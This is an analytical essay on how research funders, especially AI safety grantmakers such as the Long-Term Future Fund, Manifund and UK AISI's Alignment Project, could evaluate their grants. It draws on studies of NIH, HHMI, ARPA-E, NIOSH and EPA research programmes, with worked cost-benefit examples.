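The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce large risks to humanity's future, many of them to individuals working on AI safety. Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed 23 grants in 2021, when the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. It left out five others, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

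| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

The method was a brief search of Google and two online forums for each grantee, with a few follow-up questions. It was meant to get most of the value of an evaluation for a fraction of the work, which was sensible for grants averaging $35,000.

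The six grants with very little information received 36% of the money. Sempere at first assumed that these projects had failed, but then followed up on some grants and discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find. The share of the 23 grants that did at least as well as expected ranges from 48% if all six failed to 74% if all six succeeded. Sempere mentions a success rate of "30 to 40%", which is below this range and closer to the 41% of the money that went to the grants in the top two rows.

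The categories also can't show whether the fund had a hit, because "more successful than expected" could mean slightly better or a hundred times better. One grant in that category gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere estimated the cost at roughly seven cents a view. But the value of the videos depends on whether they lead anyone to become a researcher or a donor, and Sempere had no evidence about that. Another grant helped keep a community centre in Moscow open. Sempere rated that grant as successful as expected, based largely on the organiser's account.

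Sempere shared the assessments of individual grants with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found them at least somewhat useful, and published only these two. Most grantees were private individuals who had taken a reasonable risk, and a public verdict of failure could have hurt them even if it was wrong. That is a good reason to withhold names, but without them nobody outside the fund can check the table.

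A manager of the fund later agreed, in an online discussion, that it should publish more reviews of past grants. The fund had commissioned some work of this kind but was unhappy with the results.

### What a funder's best grants can show

Manifund, a charity that runs a funding platform, gives budgets to experts called regrantors, who choose AI safety projects to support. In a 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund argued that a few successes can be enough to show that a hits-based programme is worthwhile. Its main example is Timaeus, an interpretability group that received $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 and later merged with Resolution. Manifund treats the grant like an investor's stake and calculates that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million the whole regranting programme had cost.

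The argument is valid in principle. If one grant did more good than the entire budget would have done elsewhere, and none of the others did serious harm, the programme was worth the money even if every other grant failed, so an evaluator could stop after assessing that one grant.

But the $7.6 million comes from Resolution's $160 million grant, which is money for future research, not a result of it. The calculation also gives the early grant full credit for its share. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier Manifund review, Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway and that Manifund's money had helped the group start several months sooner. On Manifund's figures, this one success would repay the whole programme only if there was at least a 68% chance that the early grant was essential. Richardson's "probably" implies a chance below 50%. Timaeus's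 co-founder Jesse Hoogland gives Manifund more credit and is "pretty sure" that its public support played a significant role in winning later grants. The months saved were also worth something, but much less than $7.6 million.

Manifund also counts Apollo Research among its successes, as do MATS and AI Safety Camp. Manifund acknowledges that this is a weak example, because its $335,000 came after Apollo had raised $2 million from others.

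A list of successes can't show that a funder chooses well, because nearly any funder that makes enough grants will have some. If each grant had a 2% chance of success, a funder making 100 grants would have an 87% chance of at least one success, even though 2% would be a poor rate if other funders managed 5%. To judge the regrantors' skill, an evaluator would need to know how many grants they made and how similar projects did without their help.

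Manifund lists all its regrants on a public dashboard and says it publishes more detail about each one than any other AI safety grantmaker. Outsiders can therefore compare what a regrantor expected with what happened. They could study the ten grants that look best, any that may have done harm, and 20 chosen at random from the rest. The random sample would show what an ordinary grant achieves and might turn up a success that nobody had noticed.

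### Checking a funder's forecasts

A funder can also ask whether it knew which grants were risky. If its staff gave each of 100 grants a 5% chance of a major success, about five should have had one if those estimates were accurate. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) checked forecasts of this general kind across all the causes Open Philanthropy funded. Staff had made 2,850 predictions, such as "70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more countries by 2018", and scored 743 of them as true or false.

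The predictions had an average Brier score of 0.217, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answered 50%. In most probability ranges, events happened about as often as staff predicted. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those. Staff were much weaker at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, perhaps because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

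The people who made the predictions usually scored them too, and another 487 were overdue for scoring. Many of the predictions were about hiring or renewals rather than whether a grant did any good. One was that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, a decision its own staff would make. Still, this is more than most funders have published. GiveWell, which directs donations mainly to global health, has done a similar review, with results for 198 of the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023.

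### What an evaluation is worth

An evaluation is worth paying for if it is likely enough to improve a decision. For a funder, a rough formula is:

net value = p × M × g − C − M × r × t

Here p is the chance that the evaluation changes the decision, M is the money the decision affects, and g is the extra good per dollar if the funder changes course. C is the evaluation's cost, r is the share of a grant's value lost with each year of delay, and t is the delay in years.

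Suppose a funder spends $20 million a year on one research agenda. An evaluation of the agenda costs $500,000 and has a 20% chance of persuading the funder to move the $20 million to something that does 30% more good per dollar. The expected gain is 0.2 × $20 million × 0.3 = $1.2 million, which is $700,000 more than the evaluation costs.

If the funder holds back the $20 million for three months during the evaluation, and grants lose 20% of their value with each year of delay, the delay costs another $1 million and the evaluation does more harm than good.

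| Situation | Expected gain | Cost of evaluation | Cost of delay | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants continue during the evaluation | $1.2m | $0.5m | $0 | +$0.7m |
| Grants wait three months | $1.2m | $0.5m | $1.0m | −$0.3m |
| Grants continue, but a quarter of changes are equally large mistakes | $0.6m | $0.5m | $0 | +$0.1m |
| Grants wait, but the decision affects three years of funding | $3.6m | $0.5m | $1.0m | +$2.1m |

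These inputs are all invented, and a funder would have to supply its own. The result depends most on p, the chance that the evaluation changes the decision, which is easy to overestimate. The evaluation breaks even when p is about 8% with no delay, or 25% with a three-month delay. If the funder has already made up its mind, p is zero. A funder can easily check for this by asking the decision-makers beforehand what finding would change their minds.

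By the same arithmetic, small grants don't justify detailed studies. For a grant of $50,000, a 20% chance of a 30% improvement is worth $3,000, enough for a quick review like Sempere's but little more. Evaluating five agendas of $20 million each in the way described would cost $2.5 million, or 2.5% of one year's budget. This is within the range used by the UK's science and technology department, which includes UK AISI. The department expects evaluation to take up about 1–10% of a programme's budget, depending on the programme's size and how much people already know about what works (DSIT, 2025).

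Staff time may cost more than the evaluators' fees. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and says that without that person the money would usually sit unused for another year. If a year's delay reduces the money's value by 20%, using a month of that person's time for evaluation would cost about $500,000. A commenter doubted that the money had to sit unused, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving's Luke Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want other funders, some could use the money but not well enough to qualify for it, and others are waiting for staff to investigate them. If Muehlhauser is right, a funder should hire other people to evaluate its grants, and involve its grantmakers only when they know something the evaluators can't find out.

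### Fast decisions

Coefficient Giving has made its grant decisions faster in 2026. It says that it has shortened its investigations, and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It says it is moving faster because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and because organisations need time to hire and grow before they can make good use of the much larger donations it expects to follow.

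Twelve days is short, but on the assumptions above, waiting three months to spend $10 million would cost $500,000. The longer investigation would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 5% chance of saving the whole sum from a project that would achieve nothing, or a larger chance of a smaller improvement. A 5% chance seems plausible for an untested institute, so the case for speed depends heavily on how urgent the work is. If the loss from delay were 50% a year, the investigation would need a 12.5% chance.

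A funder that approves a grant quickly can also evaluate it carefully later. The less it learns before the first payment, the more useful it is to find out what that payment achieved before making the second, which may be several times larger. The funder could agree with the institute now on what the first $10 million should achieve, and have someone check progress while the work continues.

### Criteria, independence and publication

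In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, argued that the main AI safety funders judge applications informally. Several of these funders had rejected the group, so its head had first-hand experience but also a grievance. The rejection letters contained no scores, and the group could not tell what results would have been good enough. Its head had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could see beforehand how many points each result would earn. For example, they could earn up to eight points for providing the number of flats they had promised.

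The funders have some criteria. Open Philanthropy published several for its AI governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness, but warned that it would judge applications as a whole. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average is above a threshold. Neither funder publishes weights that would let an applicant predict the result. One Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any well-functioning fund has formal criteria, although many foundations and government agencies do.

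A points system works well when the funder knows what it wants and can count it. Flats are easy to count, but nobody knows how many points an alignment proposal should get for novelty, and AI safety reviewers often disagree about the same proposal. Requiring a high total could also exclude the unusual projects that hits-based funders are looking for. Open Philanthropy had a related worry in 2016, that its staff would avoid good grants that were hard to justify in public. But reviewers could still record separate scores, with a short reason for each, without letting the total decide the grant. Years later, an evaluator could check which scores had predicted how the projects turned out. Recording the scores would take a few minutes per application, and nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

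In the discussion of the training-programme audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS argued that Coefficient Giving's unpublished reviews might be better than independent ones, because the funder employs most of the people who understand both the research and the wider strategy. One reply was that a grantmaker's job is to pick the best available grant, and that measuring what an organisation changed is a related but different skill. Few AI safety grantmakers have trained in evaluation. Kidd then agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be best, but thought such a team would be very hard to hire.

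Evaluation and technical expertise both matter, and a small team could combine them. An evaluation specialist could design the comparison and collect the data, while researchers from outside the programme judge the technical work. Grantmakers have better access to private information, but they are reviewing their own decisions, and an unfavourable finding may embarrass a colleague.

Whether to publish is partly a separate question. An internal review may be enough for Coefficient Giving's own decision, but it doesn't help smaller donors or applicants choosing between fellowships. Another participant in the discussion suggested that Coefficient Giving start by publishing its existing analyses of grants above $10 million. That threshold seems sensible because such grants go to organisations that can answer criticism, unlike many of the individuals in Sempere's review. For small grants, a funder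 could publish its method and the totals without naming recipients.

### Government funders

Governments have more formal procedures. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team and its resources are likely to deliver. Researchers assigned by the fund help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and a separate panel makes the final assessment. But the guidance gives no weights for these criteria, and each of the fund's backers may also score proposals by its own. AISI says its smaller Challenge Fund asks applicants for research that wouldn't happen without the fund's money.

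The Alignment Project normally pays its grantees monthly, after they report on their milestones. Each project submits a final report, and the fund's own team checks whether the project achieved the agreed outcomes. These checks will show whether researchers did what they promised, but not what difference the fund made or whether another set of projects would have been better.

UK AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of the Alignment Project or of its other grants. DSIT has committed to publishing its evaluations promptly and listing them in a public register. It also requires an evaluation steering group for programmes that need its investment committee's approval, but those have budgets above £40 million, and the Alignment Project's first round came to about £27 million. Spending 1–10% of that amount on evaluation would still provide £270,000 to £2.7 million.

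An impact evaluation would be premature, since the fund announced its first awards only in February 2026. But the fund could already publish how closely its reviewers agreed and how much the proposals changed with the help of its researchers. It could also start following the 41 shortlisted projects it didn't fund. DSIT names small samples and the lack of a comparison group as common obstacles to evaluating science programmes. Forty-one projects are enough to reveal only a large effect, but they could show how often research of this kind goes ahead without the grant.

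## What have studies of other research funders found?

Medical research funders have kept records of rejected applicants for decades, and economists and sociologists have used those records to study the effects of getting a grant. Many of their studies compare applicants just above a funding cutoff with those just below it. The studies measure papers, citations, later grants, jobs or patents, but hardly ever whether the research solved the problem it was meant to solve.

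### What winning a grant changes

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's 2011 study of the NIH's standard research grants found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 7%. This implies that scientists who narrowly missed out still published roughly 14 papers in those years, which they could hardly have done without money. Many presumably found another funder, much as in the earlier case of two funders who would each have paid for the project alone. The study therefore estimates the effect of winning this particular grant and understates the effect of research money as a whole.

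A grant can affect a researcher's career more than their output. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the "Matthew effect", the tendency for success to bring more success, whatever the person's ability. They used a Dutch scheme that awards recent PhDs €250,000 strictly in order of score, and compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Of the winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant from the same scheme, compared with 10% of the losers. After eight years, the winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants. By 2018, 28% of them were full professors, compared with 19% of the losers. But the first grant had no visible effect on how much they published or how often others cited them.

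Part of this gap arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. This difference wasn't because losers had left academia or the country. The figures imply that 25% of the losers who applied were successful, compared with 44% of the winners who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant, which would close about a third of the gap. The rest may have arisen because reviewers treat an earlier grant as a sign of quality, or because the first grant gave winners time to write a better proposal.

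Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, seem to have found the opposite. They followed junior scientists who had applied for NIH grants between 1990 and 2005, 561 who narrowly won and 623 who narrowly lost. A near miss gave a scientist about a one in eight chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system. But among those who stayed, the near-miss group did better. Over the next five years, 16.1% of its papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The two groups published about the same number of papers per person.

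One explanation is that failure teaches people something or makes them work harder. Another is that the weaker near-miss applicants gave up, which would raise the average of those who remained even if nobody had improved. Wang and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing winners with poor records until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better, so the researchers concluded that weaker applicants giving up could not explain the whole difference.

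That test is weaker than it looks. Suppose there are 100 winners and 100 near-miss applicants. Half of each group are strong scientists, whose papers each have a 20% chance of becoming hits, and half are weaker scientists, whose papers each have a 10% chance. Everyone writes the same number of papers, and the grant has no effect on their quality. Twenty winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability, while 30 near-miss applicants leave, all of them weaker scientists.

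| Group | Strong scientists left | Weaker scientists left | Share of papers that are hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 40 | 40 | 15.0% |
| Near-miss applicants | 50 | 20 | 17.1% |
| Winners, after removing ten more weak ones | 40 | 30 | 15.7% |

The near-miss group looks better although failure taught nobody anything, and equalising the numbers doesn't remove the difference.

Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, think something like this happened. They used 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among people near the cutoff who later applied again, those who were first rejected were indeed cited more in the meantime. But when Traag and colleagues included people who had not applied again, the two groups' later citation rates were about the same. The rejected group's advantage also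 vanished among people who reapplied after ten years instead of five. One of the paper's reviewers noted that the effect seemed to come from just one funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

Wang and colleagues also ran a stricter regression discontinuity analysis, and its main results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. A funder should treat the idea that rejection improves scientists as unproven, though setbacks may still help some people and the new data don't include the NIH. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately putting obstacles in young researchers' way.

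The Matthew effect replicated better, though it was smaller than in the Dutch study. Near the cutoff, 20% of applicants who had won early-career funding went on to win later-career funding, compared with 18% of those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. A model covering all applicants gave clearer evidence that funded researchers are more likely to apply again. It estimated that 36% of average applicants would do so within five years if funded, compared with 29% if not.

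| Study | What winning changed | What it hardly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Lefgren | About one more paper in five years | Total output |
| Bol and colleagues | Later grants, applications and professorships | Papers and citations |
| Wang and colleagues | More winners stayed in the NIH system, but their papers had fewer hits | Papers per person |
| Traag and colleagues | More winners applied again | Citations, once everyone is counted |

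These results are compatible because the studies measured different things in different groups of people. A grant can help someone stay in research and win the next grant without improving their papers. If more of the weaker unsuccessful applicants then leave research, the average paper by those who remain will be better than the average paper by a winner. All of the studies that counted papers found that winning a grant has little effect on how many papers a researcher publishes.

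A recent British study fits the same pattern, with one possible exception. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, examined 814 applicants who reached the last stage of the Medical Research Council's early-career competitions. They weighted the applicants, rather than using a cutoff, so that winners and losers were similar in age, earlier funding, publications and other recorded characteristics. Winners later raised considerably more research income, but overall they did not publish more or receive more citations.

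When Stavropoulou and Viney analysed women and men separately, women who had won the award were cited more than women who had lost, while men showed no clear difference. Of the 24 female award holders interviewed, 14 had taken maternity leave during the award, and women praised its protected time and mentoring. These factors could plausibly explain a real difference between women and men, but a result that is statistically significant in one group and not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ, especially with six publication measures to choose from.

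The sample also left out 45 rejected applicants who had won a similar award from another funder. This brings the study closer to comparing funding with no funding, which Jacob and Lefgren could not do. But those 45 were probably among the best of the rejected applicants, so leaving them out makes the awards look more effective than they were.

### Longer funding and tolerance of failure

The terms of a grant may matter more than whether a scientist wins one. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biology in the United States. The NIH typically funds a defined project for three to five years and is unlikely to renew a scientist's grant if the results are poor. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, chooses scientists rather than projects. It usually appoints them for five years, lets them change direction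 freely and gives them detailed feedback. Scientists it drops get two more years of funding while they look for other support.

Mario Capecchi's career shows why this might matter. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammals, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He spent nearly all the money on it anyway, and it worked. The reviewers of his next application wrote that they were glad he had ignored the advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. As with Newton and Darwin, though, one success doesn't show how often such gambles fail.

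Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. Nobody had kept a list of the runners-up, so they drew the comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious prizes for young biologists, who still depended mainly on NIH funding. After removing scientists with no close counterpart in the other group, they had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 others. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists, then compared how much each group's output had changed.

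| Outcome | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | 55% more |
| Papers in the most-cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work | 35% more |

The HHMI scientists had more flops (last row) as well as more hits, which suggests that they took bigger risks. If HHMI had simply picked scientists who were about to become better at everything, those scientists should have had fewer flops. The HHMI scientists' papers also used newer keywords, overlapped less with their own earlier work and were cited by a wider range of journals. When they did apply to the NIH, its reviewers gave their proposals worse scores. The reviewers may have disliked the riskier ideas, or the scientists may have put less effort into proposals they didn't badly need.

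The evidence has large gaps. HHMI scientists had more money as well as more freedom, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI's selectors may also have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new, and weighting by past records can't rule this out. HHMI scientists received long appointments, freedom, feedback and a gradual end to funding if they weren't renewed, all as one package, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

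Any benefit also took years to appear. For the first three years after the appointments, the two groups published at about the same rate and had about as many highly cited papers. They began to diverge only after four or five years. An evaluator who compared them after three years would have concluded that the programme had no effect on output.

HHMI was patient with scientists but still demanded results. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28% of the remaining ones after the second, so about four in ten scientists had lost their appointments by then. A scientist's output during the first term did little to predict whether HHMI would renew the appointment, but output during the second term mattered a good deal. At each review, scientists submitted only their five best papers, so they gained nothing from publishing many minor ones.

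This suggests that a funder can tolerate failure and still use the milestones discussed earlier. It can check milestones from the start, using the early ones to give advice and deciding in advance that missing one won't end the grant. Later reviews can be much stricter. The funder would still have to end a grant early if the project turned out to be dangerous, which is seldom a concern when a biologist's idea fails.

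### Benefits outside the funder's own area

Even a patient funder will underestimate its effect if it looks for results only where it expected them. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) examines how much NIH money adds to patenting by drug and biotechnology companies. The NIH may put more money into subjects that are already promising, so simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded subjects would not show how much the money itself adds.

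Azoulay and colleagues estimated the effect of NIH funding by using differences in funding that arose by luck from the NIH's rules. Committees organised by scientific topic rank the proposals, and separate institutes, organised mostly by disease, pay for them. The cancer institute, for example, takes all the cancer proposals from the different committees, orders them by their rank within each committee, and pays for them from the top until its money runs out. Two research areas with equally good proposals can therefore receive different amounts, because the proposals near the cutoff in one area faced tougher competition for the same institute's money.

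They then linked grants to papers, and papers to the company patents that cited them, without deciding beforehand which disease a patent should concern or how soon it should appear. Because public money might merely replace private research, they also counted related company patents that cited no NIH-funded work. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The estimate rose to 2.7 patents in the published version of the study.

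About half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the NIH had meant to fund. A cancer institute that counted only cancer patents would have missed those for other diseases. Most of the funding's influence on patents was also indirect. About 10% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, while about 30% produce papers that later patents cite.

A patent is closer to practical use than a citation, but it doesn't show that any patient recovered. Many patents never become products, and a few are worth far more than the rest, so the count alone doesn't show whether the 2.3 patents were very valuable or nearly worthless.

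### Small first awards and a funder of risky projects

Some of the clearest evidence for small early grants comes from business. Sabrina Howell's 2017 study used the US Department of Energy's rankings of small firms that had applied for research grants. Winning a first award of about $150,000 increased a firm's chance of later raising venture capital from about 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. A second award of about $1 million, open only to winners of the first, had much less effect.

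Howell's explanation is that the first award paid for a prototype, which investors could then assess. Some of the most promising firms then found private money and did not apply for the second award. The department could make six or seven first awards for the price of one second award, so moving some money to the earlier stage seems worthwhile. Large grants could still be useful in other cases, since a firm with no private investors might need one to continue.

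ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, is closer to the hits-based funders in AI safety. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, assessed it in 2017, about eight years after it began funding projects. About half of its projects had published in peer-reviewed journals, a quarter had attracted further funding and 13% had obtained patents. Without a comparison group, these figures don't show how much of this was due to ARPA-E. The assessors saw no sign that the agency was failing, but it was too early to expect it to have transformed the energy system.

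In a 2020 study, Anna Goldstein and colleagues followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. These firms patented more than rejected applicants and more than other clean-energy start-ups. They also did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but not clearly better than the other start-ups, so whether they looked like a commercial success depended on the comparison group. With only 25 firms, the study could also easily have missed a moderate benefit.

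Funders could avoid much of this uncertainty by drawing lots among proposals that reviewers can't rank against each other, because the losers of the draw would be a fair comparison group. As with the proposed lottery at MATS, a small funder would have to repeat the draw many times to detect anything but a large effect. Traag and colleagues suggest drawing lots for another reason, which is that people may attach less prestige to a grant won partly by luck, so one narrow decision would have less effect on a career.

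### What carries over to AI safety

The finding that applies most directly to AI safety is that later funding is poor evidence of good research. The Dutch winners attracted far more money than the losers without producing visibly better work. Manifund valued its early grant to Timaeus by the money the group later received, and training programmes often cite the money their alumni raised or the organisations they founded. An early grant may well have caused such successes, which can matter a great deal to the people involved, but that doesn't show that the research was better than what the money would otherwise have paid for.

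Rejection probably leads some good applicants in AI safety to give up too. Bol and colleagues suggest telling rejected applicants how close they came, so that the good ones don't conclude they have no chance. The Alignment Project could easily do this for the 41 shortlisted projects it didn't fund. It would be less useful to people who had no realistic chance, and misleading encouragement could lead them to waste another year.

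The finding that a grant has little effect on output is harder to apply to AI safety. Most NIH applicants already have a university post, a laboratory and other funders to apply to. An independent safety researcher who loses a grant may have to take an unrelated job, in which case the grant could account for nearly all of their safety research. An established safety organisation in 2026 is more like an NIH applicant, because several funders are expanding quickly and at least one of them will probably fund it. A funder could therefore have a large effect with a $50,000 grant to an unknown researcher and almost none with a $5 million grant to a well-known group.

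Howell's result supports small first grants for work that other people can check, such as a working audit method or a convincing experiment. It is weaker evidence for giving such grants to theoretical work, where there may be no prototype and reviewers may disagree about the finished product as much as they did about the plan. AI safety also has fewer private investors to fund projects after the first grant. Projects usually need a second, larger grant instead, so a funder that offered only small ones could leave good projects without the money to continue.

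The HHMI results are encouraging for research such as agent foundations, whose uses are hard to name in advance. But HHMI chose from scientists who already had exceptional records, and many AI safety researchers are near the start of their careers. A more serious obstacle is that the benefits took four or five years to appear. In Anthropic's early-2027 scenario, a grant made now might produce results too late to affect the first very powerful systems. If those systems arrive later, ending the grant after two disappointing years could be the bigger mistake. Computing experiments can give results faster than experiments on mice, so the delay might be shorter in AI safety, but nobody has measured it.

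Spillovers need the most care. The NIH can usually count it as a bonus when cancer research leads to a patent for another disease, but if safety research turns out to have another use, that use may be making AI more capable, as critics say happened with RLHF. Funders should look for effects outside the agenda they paid for, as Azoulay and colleagues did, without assuming those effects are good.

Outcomes are also easier to interpret in medicine. A new drug has to go through clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it widely, so the idea in a promising paper or patent is eventually tested on patients. None of the studies here traced NIH money as far as those trials. In AI safety, even an evaluator who traced a method to a released model would have no equivalent of a clinical trial to show whether the method prevented the harm it was meant to prevent.

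## How have research programmes meant to prevent harm been evaluated?

Research on workplace safety is hard to evaluate for the same reason as AI safety research. Its successes are accidents and illnesses that don't happen, so nobody can identify, for example, a miner who would otherwise have died of lung disease. In the United States, much of this research comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government agency founded in 1970. NIOSH can recommend safer methods, but other agencies write and enforce nearly all the rules, and employers have to carry them out. An AI safety group is in much the same position when it offers a developer a new method.

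In 2004 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health hired the National Academies to assess whether its research programmes, each a set of projects on one hazard or industry, were reducing injuries and illnesses. One committee designed a common method, and eight others each used it to evaluate one programme. *Evaluating Occupational Health and Safety Research Programs* (2009), the first committee's report, describes the revised method and the lessons from those evaluations.

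### From a study to a safer workplace

The committees traced each programme from its inputs to its impact. They paid most attention to intermediate outcomes, which were actions that people outside NIOSH took because of its research, such as a regulator changing a rule or a manufacturer building a new machine. End outcomes were reductions in injuries, illnesses, deaths or exposure to hazards.

The National Academies' 2006 review of NIOSH's hearing loss programme traced several projects from research to adoption. In one, NIOSH staff studied why the noise ratings of earplugs and other hearing protectors did not accurately show how well they worked on the job, and helped the field agree on a 1997 standard for measuring this. Two other projects led to mining equipment with noise controls, which a small number of underground coal mines were using. The reviewers had no data on whether the better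 test or the quieter machines had reduced hearing damage among workers.

NIOSH asked for two scores, each a whole number from 1 to 5. The score for relevance combined the importance of the problems a programme studied with its efforts to get the results used:

| Research subjects | Very active in getting results used | Active | Not active |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Priority | 4 | 3 | 3 |
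| Lesser priority | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Not focused on priorities | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score for impact depended on what had followed from the research:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Major contribution to end outcomes or well-accepted intermediate outcomes |
| 4 | Some contribution to either |
| 3 | No such outcomes yet, but improvements are likely |
| 2 | No such outcomes yet, and only limited use is likely |
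| 1 | Little or no prospect of use |

A NIOSH programme made a "major contribution" if the improvements would not have happened when they did without it, even if others also contributed. Getting a safety measure adopted sooner therefore counted. A programme could also score 5 without evidence that injuries had fallen, if it had contributed enough to well-accepted intermediate outcomes.

The hearing loss programme scored 3 for relevance and 4 for impact. The mining programme scored 4 for both (National Academies, *Mining Safety and Health Research at NIOSH*, 2007), and the respiratory diseases programme scored 5 for relevance and 4 for impact (National Academies, *Respiratory Diseases Research at NIOSH*, 2008).

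The hearing loss programme scored higher for impact than for relevance, which seems odd. One reason is that its reviewers gave nearly equal weight to all its activities when they scored relevance, but when they scored impact they looked for worthwhile accomplishments and did not mark the programme down for its weaker parts. Their approach to impact is close to how a hits-based funder would judge a set of grants. Both approaches are defensible, but a reader who saw only the two scores would not know that the committee had calculated them differently.

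These three reviews also used an earlier wording of the scale, under which a programme could score 4 for impact by producing important knowledge and promoting it, even if nobody had documented a well-accepted outcome. Under the 2007 revision, shown above, that programme would score 3. The changes make a 4 from an early review hard to compare with a 4 from a later one, although the committee that wrote the scale described them as slight.

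### What the committees could not establish

Reviewers of NIOSH's hearing loss programme could not tell whether fewer workers were losing their hearing. NIOSH's estimate that at least 4 million workers faced dangerous noise came from data collected in the 1980s and early 1990s, before the decade under review. The programme had also done little to find out whether its training and advice reduced hearing loss.

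Mining had better records, which showed that accidents and illnesses had fallen markedly over several decades. But mine design, equipment, laws and training had all improved in the same period. The reviewers concluded that NIOSH had influenced all of these, but that the extent of its influence "cannot be quantified". Where they could not attribute an improvement to the programme, they still gave it some credit if its work could have helped. This standard was generous because, like the hoop test in process tracing, it can show only that a claim is possible.

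An evaluator therefore needs both a record of harm and a comparison. The National Academies' *Improving the Evaluation Process*, a chapter of the 2009 report, gives the example of murders at work. If these fell by 40% while all murders fell by 35%, most of the decline at work would probably have nothing to do with research on workplace safety.

The reviewers also relied heavily on evidence packages compiled by NIOSH staff, some of which ran to 900 pages or more. Some committee members worried that these packages left out details of less successful projects. Reviewing a random sample of each programme's projects would have been a simple remedy.

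Many committee members at first doubted that researchers should be held responsible for injuries that only employers and regulators could prevent. They accepted the idea partly because they could use intermediate outcomes instead, and partly because the method included listing outside obstacles. This seems a reasonable compromise, because keeping end outcomes in view made the committees ask whether anyone was safer, even when they could not answer.

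NIOSH held five more reviews between 2017 and 2019, using a modified form of contribution analysis. Each panellist scored the programme separately, and the chair averaged the scores. According to NIOSH, every programme received at least 8 out of 10. The scores may be accurate, but a funder could not have used them to decide which programme to cut. NIOSH now says it is building its capacity for evaluation instead of holding further reviews.

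### Why a study for the EPA rejected ultimate outcomes

The White House budget office wanted federal agencies to measure the efficiency of their research, preferably by its final results, and to improve that efficiency every year. For the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), that would have meant working out how much health or environmental benefit each dollar of research produced. In 2006 the EPA asked the National Academies for help.

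The answer, in the National Academies' *Are the Efficiency Metrics Used by Federal Research and Development Programs Sufficient*, a chapter of a 2008 study, was that for most research programmes such measures are "neither achievable nor valid". The committee gave three reasons:

- **Delay.** Years or decades can pass between a study and any effect on health, so the measure would describe research that finished long ago and say little about current work.
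- **Other people's decisions.** After EPA scientists finish a study, officials have to turn it into a policy, courts may review it, states usually have to implement it, and businesses have to change what they do. The researchers control none of this.
- **Findings that change the goal.** If a study finds that a suspect chemical is harmless, nobody restricts it and nobody's health improves, but the study has still prevented a pointless and perhaps expensive restriction.

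An evaluation could partly overcome the first two problems, for example by waiting longer or tracing who used the research, but the third is a flaw in the measure itself. If the EPA studied ten suspect chemicals and found nine harmless, only the tenth study could reduce illness, so the other nine would score zero. Research showing that a feared kind of AI deception doesn't arise in practice would also score zero, because it would prevent no harm directly, even though it would free people to work on something else.

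The committee distinguished process efficiency, such as how quickly an agency handles grant applications, from investment efficiency, which is whether the agency funds the right research. None of the measures agencies were using captured investment efficiency, and the committee recommended that expert panels judge it.

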